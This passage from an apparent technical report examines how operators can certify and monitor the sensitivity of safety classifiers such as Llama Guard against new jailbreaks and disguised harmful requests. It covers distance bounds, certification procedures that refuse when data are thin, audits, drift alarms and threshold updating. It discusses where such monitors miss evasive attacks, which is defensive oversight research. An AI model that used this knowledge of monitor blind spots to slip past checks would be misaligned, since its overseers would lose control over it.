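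A regression can separate two groups of texts perfectly just because each text is represented by more numbers than there are texts. Leong randomly split examples from a single population into supposed old and new groups. For one of the smaller models, the regression separated the groups with 94 per cent accuracy on its training data, but did about as well as chance on fresh data. About 30 per cent of the weights were still at the minimum. Any operator can run this test before relying on the weights, which should be close to 1 for two random halves of the same data.

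Leong recovered much of the loss in one set of tests by reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights. The new inputs in these tests were jailbreaks from public collections. The target for coverage, the share of inputs for which the system's answer includes the correct label, was 90 per cent. With 32 dimensions, coverage rose from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent for Llama Guard and from 69.0 to 89.5 per cent for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights for both collapsed again. Leong didn't measure whether the reduction restores coverage for other changes, such as paraphrased prompts.

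These figures measure coverage, not sensitivity, because the system can answer "harmful or harmless" when it is unsure, and a harmful prompt with that answer counts as covered. The old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. No weighting of harmless examples can show how a classifier treats harmful ones. The collapse of the weights doesn't depend on the labels, so it is still strong evidence against trusting estimated weights without checks.

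Estimation errors can break a guarantee even when the weights don't collapse. In the out-of-scope experiment in *Available Guardrails*, correcting with estimated instead of exact proportions raised the share of requests the system answered from 45.5 to 68.7 per cent, but lowered precision from 93.5 to 86.7 per cent, below the paper's usual target of 90.

### Keeping a margin for a stated distance

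An evaluator who doesn't know how the inputs will change can instead limit how much they may change, and certify the classifier against every population within that limit. A common measure is the total variation distance, d. For two populations P and Q, it is the largest difference between the shares that they place in any one set of inputs:

d = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Let P be the old dangerous inputs, Q the new ones, and F the set of all inputs that the classifier flags at its threshold. The old sensitivity is P(F) and the new one is Q(F). Because F is one of the sets A, the two can't differ by more than d:

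new sensitivity ≥ old sensitivity − d

This bound holds whatever the reason for the change, including a new rule, because Q can be the population of inputs that are dangerous under that rule. In the earlier example of a ban on vaping advertisements, the newly banned posts made up 200 of the 1,200 dangerous posts, so d is at most one-sixth. The bound gives a sensitivity of at least 79.3 per cent, and the true figure was 80.3 per cent (own arithmetic).

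To guarantee 95 per cent sensitivity after the change, the evaluator has to certify 95 per cent plus d beforehand. The table shows how many dangerous inputs the evaluator must test to do this at 95 per cent confidence if the classifier catches all of them (own arithmetic).

| Distance covered, d | Sensitivity to certify | Dangerous inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 99 |
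| 0.03 | 98% | 149 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 299 |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.05 | 100% | No sample is enough |

A distance of 0.03 covers a new kind of attack that makes up 3 per cent of dangerous inputs, even if the classifier misses every example. But many realistic changes are larger. The distance between the March and September mixes is 0.30, and the bound guarantees a sensitivity of only 66 per cent when the true sensitivity is 85.9 per cent. The guarantee is this low because it must hold even if the classifier caught every input that disappeared from the mix and misses every input that replaced them.

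The Hellinger distance, H, can give a tighter bound. If p(i) and q(i) are the shares of each type of input in the two populations, then

H² = 1 − Σ √(p(i) q(i))

H is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) used H to certify that a model would perform acceptably on every population that is within a stated distance and has each outcome equally common in every social group. They note that H² ≤ d ≤ √2 H, so a limit on either distance also limits the other.

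Sorting inputs into "flagged" and "not flagged" can't increase the Hellinger distance. If s is the old sensitivity and s′ the new one, it follows that

√(s s′) + √((1 − s)(1 − s′)) ≥ 1 − H²

and the guarantee is the smallest s′ that satisfies this. For the September mix, H is about 0.27 and the guaranteed sensitivity is 69.7 per cent, slightly better than 66. The Hellinger bound isn't always the tighter of the two. If a new kind of attack takes a share of 1 per cent, it guarantees only 91.2 per cent for a classifier that caught 96 per cent of the old inputs, whereas total variation guarantees 95 (own arithmetic). An operator who knows limits on both distances can use the higher guarantee.

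Dividing the population into subgroups, the other main idea in Kang and colleagues' paper, gives a larger improvement. They treat separately the case in which the subgroups' shares change but the distribution of inputs within each subgroup does not. Finding the worst permitted mix is then a small problem that a computer can solve efficiently. If the March sensitivities for the three kinds of dangerous input are taken as exact, this method gives the following guarantees for September (own arithmetic).

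| What the operator assumes | Guaranteed sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of at most 0.30 | 66.0% |
| Hellinger distance of at most 0.27 | 69.7% |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.30, and only the shares change | 84.3% |
| Hellinger distance of at most 0.27, and only the shares change | 85.5% |
| True sensitivity in September | 85.9% |

Assuming that only the shares change raises the guarantee by 16 to 18 points, far more than the choice of distance does. Per-kind certificates depend on the same assumption, which also means assuming that no new kinds of attack appear.

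The main objection to distance-based guarantees is that nobody knows the distance. To measure it, the operator would need a labelled sample of the new dangerous inputs, and with such a sample it would be simpler to measure sensitivity directly. Comparing raw texts doesn't help, because two samples of long prompts rarely share a text, so they look completely different even if they come from the same population. Comparing broad features, such as topic or language, can miss changes within each topic or language, so it gives only a lower bound on the true distance, and a guarantee needs an upper bound.

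An operator can report the distance as a tolerance, such as "sensitivity stays above 95 per cent as long as no more than 3 per cent of dangerous inputs change". This statement needs no forecast, and readers can judge whether 3 per cent is enough. It is more honest than assuming that next quarter's change will be no larger than the largest one in past records. That assumption may be reasonable for gradual changes in ordinary use, but an attacker who publishes a new method can exceed any past change in a week.

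### Refusing to certify

Some methods return no certificate when the data can't support one. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied a system that, on new traffic, must answer at least a stated share of requests and get no more than a stated share of those answers wrong. Without the first requirement, the system could meet the second by answering almost nothing. This structure is similar to a minimum sensitivity combined with a limit on false alarms, although it doesn't guarantee sensitivity.

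They assume covariate shift and a ratio w(x) that never exceeds a known limit B. For a content classifier, this assumption alone guarantees that if no type of dangerous input becomes more than B times as common, the miss rate can't grow by more than a factor of B. With B at 6 and a miss rate of 4 per cent, the new sensitivity is at least 76 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent, the evaluator would have to certify a miss rate below 0.83 per cent, which takes 358 dangerous inputs without a miss (own arithmetic). A ratio limit allows rare types of input to become much more common, but it doesn't cover types that were absent before.

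Their practical procedure works as follows:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells before looking at the data, and assume that w(x) is the same for every input in a cell.
2. Estimate the ratio for each cell from part of the old and new data, with an allowance for estimation error.
3. For each threshold on a fixed list, compute an upper limit on the weighted error from labelled old examples, and a lower limit on the share of requests answered from unlabelled new ones.
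4. Certify a threshold that meets both limits, or refuse if there is none.

The amount of data required depends on the slack, the gap between the share of requests the operator promises to answer and the largest share any threshold could answer within the error limit. When the slack is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of examples needed, both labelled and unlabelled.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a limit on the ratio isn't enough by itself. If the procedure is given B but no other information about how the traffic has changed, then however large the sample, there is a population on which both promises are achievable but any valid procedure refuses at least half the time. The cells remove this problem because the procedure then has to estimate only a limited number of ratios.

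In simulations of 1,024 settings, the procedure issued certificates in 583 with the exact ratios but in only 8 with estimated ratios. The researchers found no wrong certificates in either case. A method that treated the estimated ratios as exact violated its guarantees significantly more often than allowed in 662 settings. Weighted conformal prediction, which isn't designed to meet both guarantees at once, did so in 40. A procedure that issues no certificate in more than 99 per cent of settings, as this one does with estimated ratios, is of little practical use, though that is better than giving false assurances in hundreds of settings.

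A refusal is more useful with a reason. The procedure can report whether it lacked labelled old examples or unlabelled new ones, so the operator knows which to collect. A separate diagnosis may suggest that no threshold could meet both guarantees, in which case the operator needs a better model or a weaker guarantee. When Liu and colleagues moved a question-answering system from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to NewsQA, a set about news stories, the procedure refused, and a later diagnosis suggested that no such threshold existed.

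The certificates still depend on the ratio being uniform within each cell. In an adversarial simulation, the researchers made the ratio rise and fall with the error rate within cells. The procedure couldn't detect this from its data and issued wrong certificates.

### Combining old data with a few new examples

An operator who has labelled some of the new inputs can retrain the classifier. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) study how to use a large old dataset alongside a small new one when both classes have changed. Earlier methods of this type assumed that the class with the error limit would stay the same. For a content classifier, that class has to be the dangerous inputs, so those methods don't cover changes in the dangerous inputs, which are the most worrying kind.

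The difficulty is that a 5 per cent miss rate on the old dangerous inputs may correspond to 2 or 20 per cent on the new ones. The procedure finds a suitable limit for the old data in three steps:

1. Using only the new examples, keep every candidate classifier whose miss rate is within the limit plus a margin, and whose false-alarm rate is close to the best available.
2. Find the strictest limit on old misses, but no stricter than the limit for new ones, that at least one of these candidates meets, and discard the candidates that exceed it.
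3. Among the rest, choose one with few false alarms on both the old and the new harmless inputs. If no candidate does well on both, ignore the old harmless inputs.

Kalan and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier is about as good as one trained on the new data alone, even if the old data are misleading, and better if the old data are informative. Its miss rate on new inputs can exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of new dangerous examples.

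They tested the method on detecting heavy rain, using weather records from one location as the old data and from another as the new data. They had 40 new examples of each class, between 50 and 950 old ones, and an error limit of 10 per cent. When the old data were informative, the method kept the error close to the limit, while training on the new data alone exceeded it by more. When the old data were misleading, the method did about as well as training on the new data alone.

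Getting close to the limit doesn't certify the classifier, and the proof requires far larger samples than these. By the theorem's constants, the guarantee for a 5 per cent limit at 95 per cent confidence needs at least about 85,000 new dangerous examples (own arithmetic). An operator with that many could certify almost any classifier directly, so the method is more useful for building the new classifier than for proving its sensitivity. The operator can train on some of the new dangerous examples and keep at least 59 others for an ordinary binomial certificate.

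### Why an unseen kind can't have a guarantee

No method can guarantee a sensitivity above zero for a new kind of harmful content without labelled examples of it, unless the classifier flags everything or someone assumes a link between the old inputs and the new ones.

Suppose a classifier leaves at least one possible input, x, unflagged, and could face either of two futures. In the first, the new kind of attack consists only of inputs the classifier flags, and in the second, it consists only of x. The old data are the same in both, so a procedure that uses only those data issues its certificate equally often in both. In the second future, sensitivity to the new kind is zero, so any certificate of sensitivity above zero is wrong. A procedure that is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time in every possible future can therefore issue such a certificate at most 5 per cent of the time, even in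 the first future, where it would be true.

This argument also applies to distance-based guarantees. Such a guarantee can hold overall sensitivity above 95 per cent when 3 per cent of dangerous inputs are of a new kind, but only because it allows for the classifier missing all of that 3 per cent.

Random flagging is a partial exception. If the system flags a random 5 per cent of the inputs that the classifier would have let through, it catches at least 5 per cent of any new kind of attack on average. But it also flags at least 5 per cent of harmless inputs, and a 95 per cent guarantee would require flagging at least 95 per cent of harmless inputs. Without assumptions about a new kind of attack, no method can guarantee better results than flagging at random.

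## Checking sensitivity after deployment

An operator who can't guarantee sensitivity to new attacks in advance has to measure it while the classifier is in use. This is difficult because the misses are among the inputs the classifier let through, which normally nobody reviews.

### Where the misses are

Suppose a service receives 10 million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and its classifier flags 1 per cent of all inputs. Reviewers read all 100,000 flagged inputs and find that 500 are dangerous. Users report another 10 that the classifier missed. From these records, the classifier seems to have caught 500 of 510 dangerous inputs, or 98 per cent. Its true sensitivity is 50 per cent, because it also missed 490 that nobody reported.

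Medical researchers call this error verification bias. Doctors are more likely to order an invasive or expensive confirmatory test for patients whose first test was positive. As a result, the calculation leaves out many of the patients whom the first test missed. The usual remedy is to give the confirmatory test to a random sample of patients, regardless of their first result.

A content service can do the same by labelling a random sample of unflagged inputs, but dangerous inputs are so rare that the sample will usually contain none. The table shows the expected results of labelling 10,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged inputs each day (own arithmetic).

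| True sensitivity | Misses per day | Misses the audit finds per day, on average | Chance that the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.5 | 60% |

On most days, the audit finds no misses in either case. After such a day, the operator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 2,970 dangerous inputs got through, by the exact binomial formula. If reviewers confirmed 950 catches that day, sensitivity could still be as low as 24 per cent. To show that no more than 50 a day get through, the operator would need about 593,000 labels without a miss, or 59 days of audits (own arithmetic), and the mix of inputs may change several times in that period.

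An audit of unflagged inputs also gives only a number of misses, which can rise because sensitivity fell or because more people sent dangerous inputs. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) therefore recommends sampling both pools. If C is a lower limit on the number of dangerous inputs the classifier caught, and M an upper limit on the number it missed, then

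sensitivity ≥ C / (C + M)

For a 95 per cent certificate, the paper's worked example allows each limit a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong.

### Ways to find more of the misses

Labellers find more misses if they concentrate on the inputs most likely to be dangerous. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. For a post with C views and a risk score s, the chance of selection is proportional to

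C × (s + ε)

where the small constant ε gives even posts with very low scores some chance. The estimate then divides each selected post's contribution by its chance of selection, so posts with high scores don't count for too much.

Suppose that 40 of the 50 daily misses are in the 1 per cent of unflagged inputs that scored just below the threshold. If labellers take half of their 10,000 inputs from that 1 per cent and half from the rest, they find about two misses a day instead of 0.05. But if a new disguise adds 500 misses a day with very low scores, they find one of those only about every four days. Each one found stands for almost 2,000 inputs, so the estimate jumps from around 40 misses a day to around 2,000 (own arithmetic). Score-weighted sampling therefore works well for misses just below the threshold but badly for misses with very low scores.

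Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, which Dobi and colleagues say costs less than a tenth as much as human review and takes about a fifteenth of the time. False positives are the main problem, as with any labelling of rare content. In the random audit above, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1 per cent of harmless inputs as harmful would produce about ten false misses a day, or 200 for each real one (own arithmetic). People can easily recheck those ten, but this won't reveal harmful inputs that both the labelling model and the classifier overlook.

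User reports are a poor substitute for sampling. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their estimates and confirmed reports, and they note that some users don't report content they were looking for. For example, someone who asked for instructions for making a poison has no reason to report receiving them.

A second detector can search all the unflagged traffic. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, the share of its confirmed catches that the first classifier also caught is an estimate of the first classifier's sensitivity. For example, if the second detector catches 800 dangerous inputs and the first flagged 760 of them, the estimate is 95 per cent. But suppose there are 1,000 dangerous inputs, and 300 of them use a disguise that fools both. The first catches 665 of the other 700, the second catches 560, and 532 are caught by both. The estimate is still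 95 per cent, but the first classifier's true sensitivity is 66.5 per cent (own arithmetic).

The operator can also plant test cases by sending known dangerous inputs through the live system. If the classifier usually catches 285 of 300 planted cases and one day catches 150, something in the system has changed. Planted cases would probably have exposed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, described earlier.

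Planted cases can't reveal a change in what users send. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this limitation to tell whether an alarm was caused by a change in a product or in the language model that judges its output. The judge regularly scores a fixed set of examples that people have labelled. A change in the product can't affect those examples, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced the judge with a different version, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. Similarly, steady results on planted cases rule out a broken content classifier, but attackers may still have found a new way to disguise harmful content.

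### Drift alarms

Some methods need no new labels. A drift alarm compares the inputs or scores the system receives now with an earlier reference sample. Leong tested an alarm based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90 per cent of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60 per cent of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. The alarm uses the latest 100 or 200 scores. To set its threshold, Leong ran 50 streams without a change, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

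Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from a different source, mostly harmful ones. The sources included paraphrased harmful requests, real jailbreaks and prompts in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. Leong ran 800 tests across four classifiers, five sources, two window sizes and 20 repetitions. A test counted as a detection only if the alarm sounded after the change and did not sound on a matching stream without one. By this standard, the alarm detected 86.8 per cent of the changes. It eventually sounded in every test, so all the failures were false alarms. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 inputs. The average delay over both windows for each pair of classifier and source ranged from about 24 inputs for one of the smaller classifiers on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

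False alarms became much more common when the harmless traffic was more varied. For one classifier, the rate was 4.3 per cent on uniform traffic and 23.4 per cent on a mixture of general prompts, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6 per cent. An operator should therefore calibrate a drift alarm on its own traffic and recalibrate it when its services change.

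In these tests, a stream of mostly harmful prompts completely replaced the harmless ones. An attack on a real service usually arrives mixed with a lot of ordinary traffic. In a simulation of such mixing, the KS alarm reached 80 per cent detection only when at least 20 per cent of inputs came from the new source. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4 per cent after about 930 inputs. Leong does not claim that CUSUM is reliable on varied traffic, because two runs of that test gave contradictory false-alarm rates.

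The KS alarm detects changed scores, and Leong says explicitly that the tests don't measure lost accuracy. Scores can change a lot while sensitivity stays the same, as in the earlier example of chemistry homework. In the example service, dangerous inputs make up 0.01 per cent of traffic, so if every one of them started to score zero, sensitivity would collapse but no cumulative share would move by more than 0.01 percentage points. The standard KS test would need about 370 million inputs in each sample, or 37 days of traffic, to detect a gap of that size (own arithmetic). Ordinary variation in the harmless inputs would hide the gap long before then.

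### Estimating errors instead of changes

Two other methods try to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) trains a simple statistical model to predict whether each of a classifier's decisions is correct, using 12 signals from the classifier's outputs, such as its confidence in its top answer. The filter averages the predicted probability of a correct decision over the labelled test data and over a batch of new, unlabelled data. It returns "suitable" only if a statistical test shows that the average for the new data is no more than a chosen margin below the average for the test data. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". Requiring this evidence is right, because without it a small or ambiguous batch could pass by default.

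In nearly 29,000 experiments on classifying land use from satellite images, the filter never accepted a batch on which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points. On online comments labelled for toxicity, it made the right decision 93.3 per cent of the time and wrongly accepted 0.2 per cent of unsuitable batches. All those comments came from the same population as the test data, so this result doesn't show how the filter would handle a new kind of abuse.

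The filter's guarantee requires its probabilities to be right on the new data. Pouget and colleagues recommend checking this with a small labelled sample from the new users and correcting the margin:

new margin = old margin + error on test data − error on new data

Suppose the permitted fall is 3 points, and the filter overestimates accuracy by 4 points on the new sample but estimates it correctly on the test data. The new margin is 3 − 4 = −1, so estimated accuracy must be at least 1 point higher on the new data than on the test data (own arithmetic). Without this correction, the filter may fail when the classifier is confidently wrong about a new attack. The researchers also assume that users don't try to deceive the filter.

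For harmful content, a bigger problem is that the filter checks accuracy. In the example service, a fall in sensitivity from 95 per cent to zero would lower accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points (own arithmetic), far below any margin an operator would choose.

Sandoval and Topcu's Regime-Conditional Verification is better suited to this problem because it separately monitors inputs the classifier labeled safe and those it labeled unsafe. For each group, a small component uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that the decision is correct. The monitor tracks how often this probability falls below 0.5 and below 0.95, and raises an alarm if either rate stays above its usual level. A rise among inputs labeled safe suggests more missed harmful inputs, and a rise among those labeled unsafe suggests more false positives.

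To test the monitor, Sandoval and Topcu sent 2,000 ordinary items through Llama Guard 3. They then mixed in a category of harmful content that they had kept out of the component's training, and raised its share steadily from zero to 30 per cent over the next 19,000 items. They ran ten such campaigns ten times each, and repeated the test with a KS alarm on the classifier's scores:

| Monitor | Campaigns detected | Median share of new content at the alarm | False alarms in runs without a campaign |
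|---|---|---|---|
| Regime-Conditional Verification | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS alarm on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

The new monitor reacted slightly earlier but had far more false alarms, so the table gives no clear reason to prefer it. Its advantage is that an alarm indicates a type of error. Neither result is much evidence about rare attacks, since a share of 11.5 per cent would be over a million inputs a day in the example service. That service also receives 19,000 inputs in less than three minutes. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 14 in 90 per period of that length, the monitor would raise about 80 false alarms a day (own arithmetic), so the operator would have to recalibrate it for much longer periods.

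Both methods can fail to raise an alarm when something is wrong. Sandoval and Topcu also ran sequences of campaigns, updating the reference traffic after each repair. In two sequences, a later campaign triggered no alarm because the reference already contained so much attack material that the counts barely changed. Nobody labelled inputs in those cases, so nobody could tell whether either campaign had done harm.

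### Tests that can run every day

Even an operator with fresh labels can't just repeat the original certification test. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the operator tested a new sample every day for 30 days, a classifier exactly at the minimum would fail at least once about 79 per cent of the time (own arithmetic). Checking after every new observation causes a similar problem. When Li ran a standard test this way on a rolling window of data, it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of streams where nothing had changed.

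Betting tests avoid this. Suppose the rule permits a miss rate of 5 per cent. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new dangerous input that the true rate is higher. Let X be 1 if the classifier misses the input and 0 if it catches it. The stake, or wealth, then changes as follows:

W(t) = W(t − 1) × [1 + λ(t) × (X(t) − 0.05)], with W(0) = 1

Before seeing each result, the operator chooses a bet size λ(t) between 0 and 20. With λ at 2, each catch multiplies the wealth by 0.9 and each miss multiplies it by 2.9. If the miss rate is exactly 5 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 2.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the miss rate is lower, the wealth shrinks on average.

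Ville's inequality limits how often a gambler in such a game can get rich. If the miss rate never exceeds 5 per cent, then

P(W(t) ≥ 1/δ at any time t) ≤ δ

With δ at 5 per cent, the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check it after every input and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. Three misses at the start would trigger the alarm, since 2.9³ is about 24.

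The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a range for the miss rate that the operator can update after every observation. The operator plays a separate game against each possible miss rate, betting on both higher and lower values, and discards the rate if the wealth in that game reaches 20. If the true rate stays constant, there is a 95 per cent chance that the operator never discards it. An ordinary confidence interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true rate only at one moment chosen in advance.

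The price is that the operator needs more data to find a real problem than with a single test of a well-chosen size. In a simulation of repeated checks in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), three tests of this type raised false alarms in only about 2 per cent of runs, although the limit was 5 per cent. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the average delay:

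delay ≈ log(1/δ) / average growth of log wealth per observation

If sensitivity falls to 85.9 per cent, as in the earlier example of requests hidden in code, well-chosen bets trigger an alarm after about 50 labelled dangerous inputs. If it falls only to 94 per cent, the alarm takes about 3,000 such inputs (own arithmetic).

Those inputs must be a fair sample of all dangerous inputs, including the unflagged ones. If the operator has only the daily audit of 10,000 unflagged inputs, it can bet that more than 50 misses a day are getting through. The alarm then takes roughly five days to go off if sensitivity falls to 50 per cent, but more than five months if it falls to 90 per cent (own arithmetic). Although a single day's audit provides almost no information, repeated random audits can detect a collapse reasonably quickly, but they are too slow to detect a moderate decline.

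Ville's inequality also depends on its assumptions. Leong used a betting test to monitor average scores, and had to estimate the normal average from a sample. In simulations, false-alarm rates were at most 0.8 per cent when the test was given the true average, and up to 4.5 per cent when it used an estimate from 500 scores. A bet against a fixed minimum sensitivity avoids this error, because the rule sets that minimum. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports a more serious problem. (A martingale is a fair game of the type described above.) On real streams of forecasts, detectors with guarantees of this kind raised alarms in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends running the exact software on data without a change and publishing the false-alarm rate alongside the theoretical limit.

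### Adjusting the threshold after every label

Instead of waiting for an alarm, the operator can move the threshold continuously. The method, which Leong and *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* credit to Gibbs and Candès (2021), keeps a working miss rate, a(t), and sets the threshold so that this share of the dangerous reference sample scores below it. After each labelled dangerous input, it updates the rate:

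a(t + 1) = a(t) + γ × (α − X(t))

α is the permitted miss rate and γ is the step size. With α at 5 per cent and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.475 percentage points and makes the classifier stricter. A catch raises it by 0.025 points, so one miss cancels 19 catches.

Adding up all the updates over T inputs gives

average miss rate = α + [a(1) − a(T + 1)] / (γT)

If the working rate falls to zero or below, the classifier flags everything and can't miss, so the rate can never fall below −γ. If the rate starts at 5 per cent, the total number of misses can therefore exceed the permitted 5 per cent of labelled inputs by at most 11. After 1,000 labelled inputs, the average miss rate is at most 6.1 per cent (own arithmetic). This holds even if attackers change their methods every day, since the proof makes no assumption about the inputs. However, the method may meet this limit by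 flagging a huge number of harmless inputs.

A good long-run average miss rate can include some very bad weeks. Suppose the classifier catches 1,000 easy dangerous inputs in a row. The working miss rate rises from 5 to 30 per cent, which makes the classifier much more lenient. Attackers then switch to a disguise that the method can catch only by flagging everything. The classifier misses the next 64 labelled inputs before the working rate falls below zero and the method flags everything. The average miss rate over the whole period is still only 6 per cent (own arithmetic). If the operator finds and labels 64 dangerous inputs a week, the new attack gets through for a week. Larger steps would shorten that period but make the threshold jump after every miss.

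The labels must again include harmful inputs that the classifier missed. An operator who labels only flagged inputs records only catches, and each catch makes the classifier more lenient. After 3,800 catches, the working miss rate would reach 100 per cent and the classifier would stop flagging anything (own arithmetic). Verification bias is most harmful here because the biased records control the threshold.

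### Responding to an alarm

The first step is to check whether the alarm is real. Staff at Pinterest relabel the same posts and send those that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting that anything has changed. This takes little labour and can prevent a serious mistake.

If the alarm is real, the operator can lower the threshold or send more inputs to human reviewers. The table (own arithmetic) continues the example of the service with 10 million inputs a day. It uses the earlier bell-curve model and assumes that new ways of disguising dangerous inputs have lowered their average score and cut sensitivity from 95 to 50 per cent.

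| Response | Sensitivity afterwards | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None, but 450 more misses than before |
| Review the 1% of unflagged inputs with the highest scores | 61% | 825 hours of reading |
| Lower the threshold to the level that used to give 99% | 75% | 380,000 false alarms |
| Lower the threshold until sensitivity is 95% again | 95% | 2.3 million false alarms |

The figure for human review assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that the system withholds each answer until they finish. The review would require about 100 people reading eight hours a day. Lowering the threshold works immediately, but the setting that used to be very cautious now catches only three-quarters of dangerous inputs. The operator needs labelled examples of the new attack to choose the right setting.

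Suspending the certificate takes almost no work and stops customers and regulators from relying on an outdated figure, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself because the same inputs still get through. If the law or a contract requires a valid certificate, the operator must also take the service offline. This stops the misses but disrupts the service for every legitimate user, needlessly if the alarm was false.

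A retest restores the certificate if the classifier passes. It needs at least 59 new dangerous inputs from current traffic to certify a minimum sensitivity of 95 per cent. Finding that many by random sampling at this prevalence takes about 4,900 hours of labelling, as calculated earlier, or six days for 100 labellers. Score-weighted sampling is faster, but the evaluator has to account for the weights. For comparison, American makers of flu tests have 30 days to get their products tested when a new strain causes an emergency.

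Sandoval and Topcu studied a further response, in which the operator repairs the small component that corrects the classifier. After each alarm, they labelled 300 recent items, retrained the component, and checked it on another 300. If it failed, they added more labels, up to 1,200. A repair counted as successful if sensitivity was no more than 5 percentage points below its earlier level and the false-alarm rate had risen by no more than 5 points. The repair succeeded in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels in total, and the other 21 needed a retrained classifier. In 35 of the 79 successful repairs, sensitivity was no higher than before the repair.

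The test for accepting a repair is too weak to replace a certificate. In one case, the 300 items included only 47 dangerous ones, too few to certify 95 per cent sensitivity even with no misses. In a sequence of campaigns, each repaired system became the reference for the next, so the standard can also fall over time. After four repairs, measured sensitivity could be 20 percentage points below the original level without breaking the rule (own arithmetic). An operator with a fixed minimum should check every repaired system against that minimum.

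*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* points out that none of the methods it reviews, including online conformal updating, limits the harm caused by responding to a false alarm. In its experiments, the damage came from the response to the alarm. The operator therefore has to weigh the harm of responding to a false alarm against the harm of waiting.

Suppose sensitivity falls to 50 per cent, the audit takes five days to detect the drop, checking takes one day, and the retest takes six. If the operator takes no other action, about 5,400 more dangerous inputs get through over those 12 days than would at 95 per cent sensitivity. If the operator lowers the threshold to the old 99 per cent setting as soon as the check is complete, about 3,900 more get through. Using the lower threshold during the six-day retest therefore prevents about 1,500 misses but causes about 2.3 million false alarms,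 or about 1,500 for each miss prevented (own arithmetic).
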